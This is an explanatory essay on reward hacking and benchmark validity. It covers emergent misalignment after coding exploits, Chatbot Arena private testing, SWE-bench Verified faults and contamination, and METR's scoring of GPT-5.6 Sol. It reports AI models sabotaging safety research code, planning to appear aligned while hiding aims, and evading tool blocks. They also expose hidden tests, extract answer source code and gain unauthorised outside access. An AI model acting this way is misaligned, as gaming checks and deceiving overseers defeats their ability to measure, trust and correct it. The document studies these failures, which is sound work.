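An auditor could have found this fault before training by adding a goblin to some answers and scoring them again, but nobody had a reason to try. No benchmark result fell, because one goblin in an answer does no harm. An auditor could more realistically compare how often the model uses each word before and after a training run, which does not require guessing what will change. This comparison would detect the habit only after training had begun to create it, but before the developer used the model's outputs to train another model.

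### Known exploits with unexpected effects

In both cases, the policy did more of what it was rewarded for. Training on a faulty scorer can also change behaviour that the scorer never evaluates. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, chosen because they were vulnerable to these exploits. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

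At about the same point in training, the model began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear aligned while hiding other aims. RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but, as Rogero notes, not from more complex tasks.

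The researchers knew the exploits in advance, which is the information a scorer audit tries to provide. That was enough to predict the cheating. But the verifiers only checked programs and did not reward sabotage or deceptive reasoning about goals, so a complete list of the verifiers' errors would not have included either.

As one remedy, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly every case, but the unrelated misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The verifiers had the same faults with and without the extra line, so auditing them would have produced the same findings for two very different models.

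This study includes comparison runs, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the other cases here. It is less useful for estimating how often the problem occurs, because the researchers taught the model to cheat and picked environments where it could.

Developers can look for such effects by testing the trained model on tasks unlike those it trained on, but these tests can also miss problems. Several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company found no single root cause in training, so the incidents do not show that any particular scorer was to blame.

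### Picking the best of many on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard can become a target even if nobody trains on its scores. Chatbot Arena, the voting website, let companies test unreleased versions of a model privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. A company could publish only its highest-scoring version, which is best-of-N applied to whole models.

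This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good, because the top scorer probably got lucky with its votes (regressional Goodhart). The table shows the expected inflation in that case, assuming normally distributed errors. The standard error of 11 points matches an experiment described below, and the one of 6.3 points is what 3,000 votes would give against evenly matched opponents, ignoring ties.

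| Versions tested | Inflation, standard error of 11 | Inflation, standard error of 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. In their summary they give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in the main text they give about 50 from testing 20. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's result depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

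To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, since two identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, but choosing the best of several noisy scores is enough to produce a bias. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's first reply skipped over the problem of companies choosing their best score and hiding the rest.

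New votes reduce this bias. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 9,000 cast after release, a 14-point inflation falls to about 4 points. Arena also said it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

New votes do not help if voters reward the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. A gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time between equally good versions, so voters probably preferred one of them. Arena argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true if the version voters prefer is also more useful, and not just written in a style they like.

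Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect from the site. In a fine-tuning experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0 to 70% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts for which a language model judges the responses, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a separate benchmark that uses no human votes.

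Singh and colleagues justified using ArenaHard by its 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena. As with the proxies discussed earlier, that correlation may not hold once a model is trained to do well on one of the two measures. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can optimise for ArenaHard, but it is unknown how much the same training would raise human votes on Chatbot Arena.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew about it, while Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any company can submit as many versions as capacity allows. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

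A buyer who knew how many versions each company had tested and how many votes each version had received could have predicted the inflation from noise. For Llama 4, those counts would not have been enough. The researchers had no access to the private scores, so they cannot say how much Meta gained or whether it published its highest-scoring version.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after an unusually careful static audit. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older set, and the team removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

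In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, only one of which concerns how developers trained later models.

Some faults were present from the start. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

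These are false negatives, and optimisation did not cause them. A better audit could have found them in 2024, perhaps by asking several programmers to solve each problem from the description alone and checking whether their correct solutions passed.

The faults mattered more as models improved. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. If solving these requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, the benchmark can barely distinguish strong models from one another. OpenAI reviewed only problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362. The review also did not estimate how often the tests accept wrong solutions.

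The other reason is contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the problems or their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had gained over the previous six months. Memorisation does not necessarily explain that gain, but it could affect scores by a similar amount.

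OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its test can't show how much of each model's score comes from memory.

Contamination can happen without any attempt to raise the score, because developers train on public code and the benchmark consists of public code. The reviewers in 2024 could have foreseen this risk but could not have measured how much later models would memorise. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

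Training can teach a model to look up answers. Rogero describes an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen team tracked SWE-bench Verified scores during training with and without a block on reward hacking. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Xiaomi introduced its environment screening because its early agents had also downloaded published fixes.

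OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark after finding that models remembered much less of it. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI had checked what models remember, but an agent with the right tools can find an answer it never memorised.

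### How METR counts cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability with a 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

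METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

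The result depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. The last column of the table uses an invented example of 100 attempts at tasks of one length, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cheats.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
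| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 70% |

In the example, the same attempts put the model below, at or above the 50% line that defines its time horizon, depending on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which in effect assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

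METR used the scorer to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and does not report that OpenAI trained the model on these tasks. The model probably learned to exploit tests in other training. An audit of METR's tests on answers from earlier models could therefore have given a good result that did not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR discovered the problem by examining the new model's behaviour.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect the cheating rate. In an earlier METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only the methods the task's designer intended. Even 70% is high enough that instructions alone would not have made the scores reliable.

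METR can also count only the cheating it detects. Any cheats that it missed went into the 11.3-hour estimate as honest successes.

### Missing comparisons and unreported successes

Few of these cases include a comparison that isolates the cause. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, and its explanation of how they combined is an informed judgement. Claims about the effect of contamination in SWE-bench Verified also rest on informed judgement, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical frontier models with and without the benchmark's solutions.

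Much of the evidence also comes from organisations describing their own conduct. OpenAI chose what to publish about GPT-4o, and its employees' account differs from the published one in places. METR is independent, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review covered confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate incidents at Anthropic, with access to employees and to records beyond those incidents.

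The most serious limit of this evidence is how cases become public. Suppose a developer evaluates 100 updates. The evaluations flag 10, of which 5 would go wrong if released, and clear 90, of which 9 go wrong. The evaluations are useful, because the risk is 50% for a flagged update and 10% for a cleared one. But if the developer releases only the 90, every failure the public hears about will involve an update that passed its evaluations. Outsiders could easily conclude that the evaluations are worthless, because they would not hear about the five failures that were prevented.

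To estimate how well checks predict behaviour, researchers would need results for every update, including those that went well and those a developer held back. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it has not published comparable records of what each check predicted and how the model then behaved.

Experiments in which hacking fails to appear help to correct this bias. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes attempts to induce hacking through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known exploits. The researchers varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model received feedback on a first attempt. Their models, mainly Qwen 3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A known loophole can therefore stay unused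 through many training runs, and such runs rarely lead to a public report. The models tested are smaller than those in the companies' cases, so the result doesn't show that frontier models are safe to train on faulty tests.
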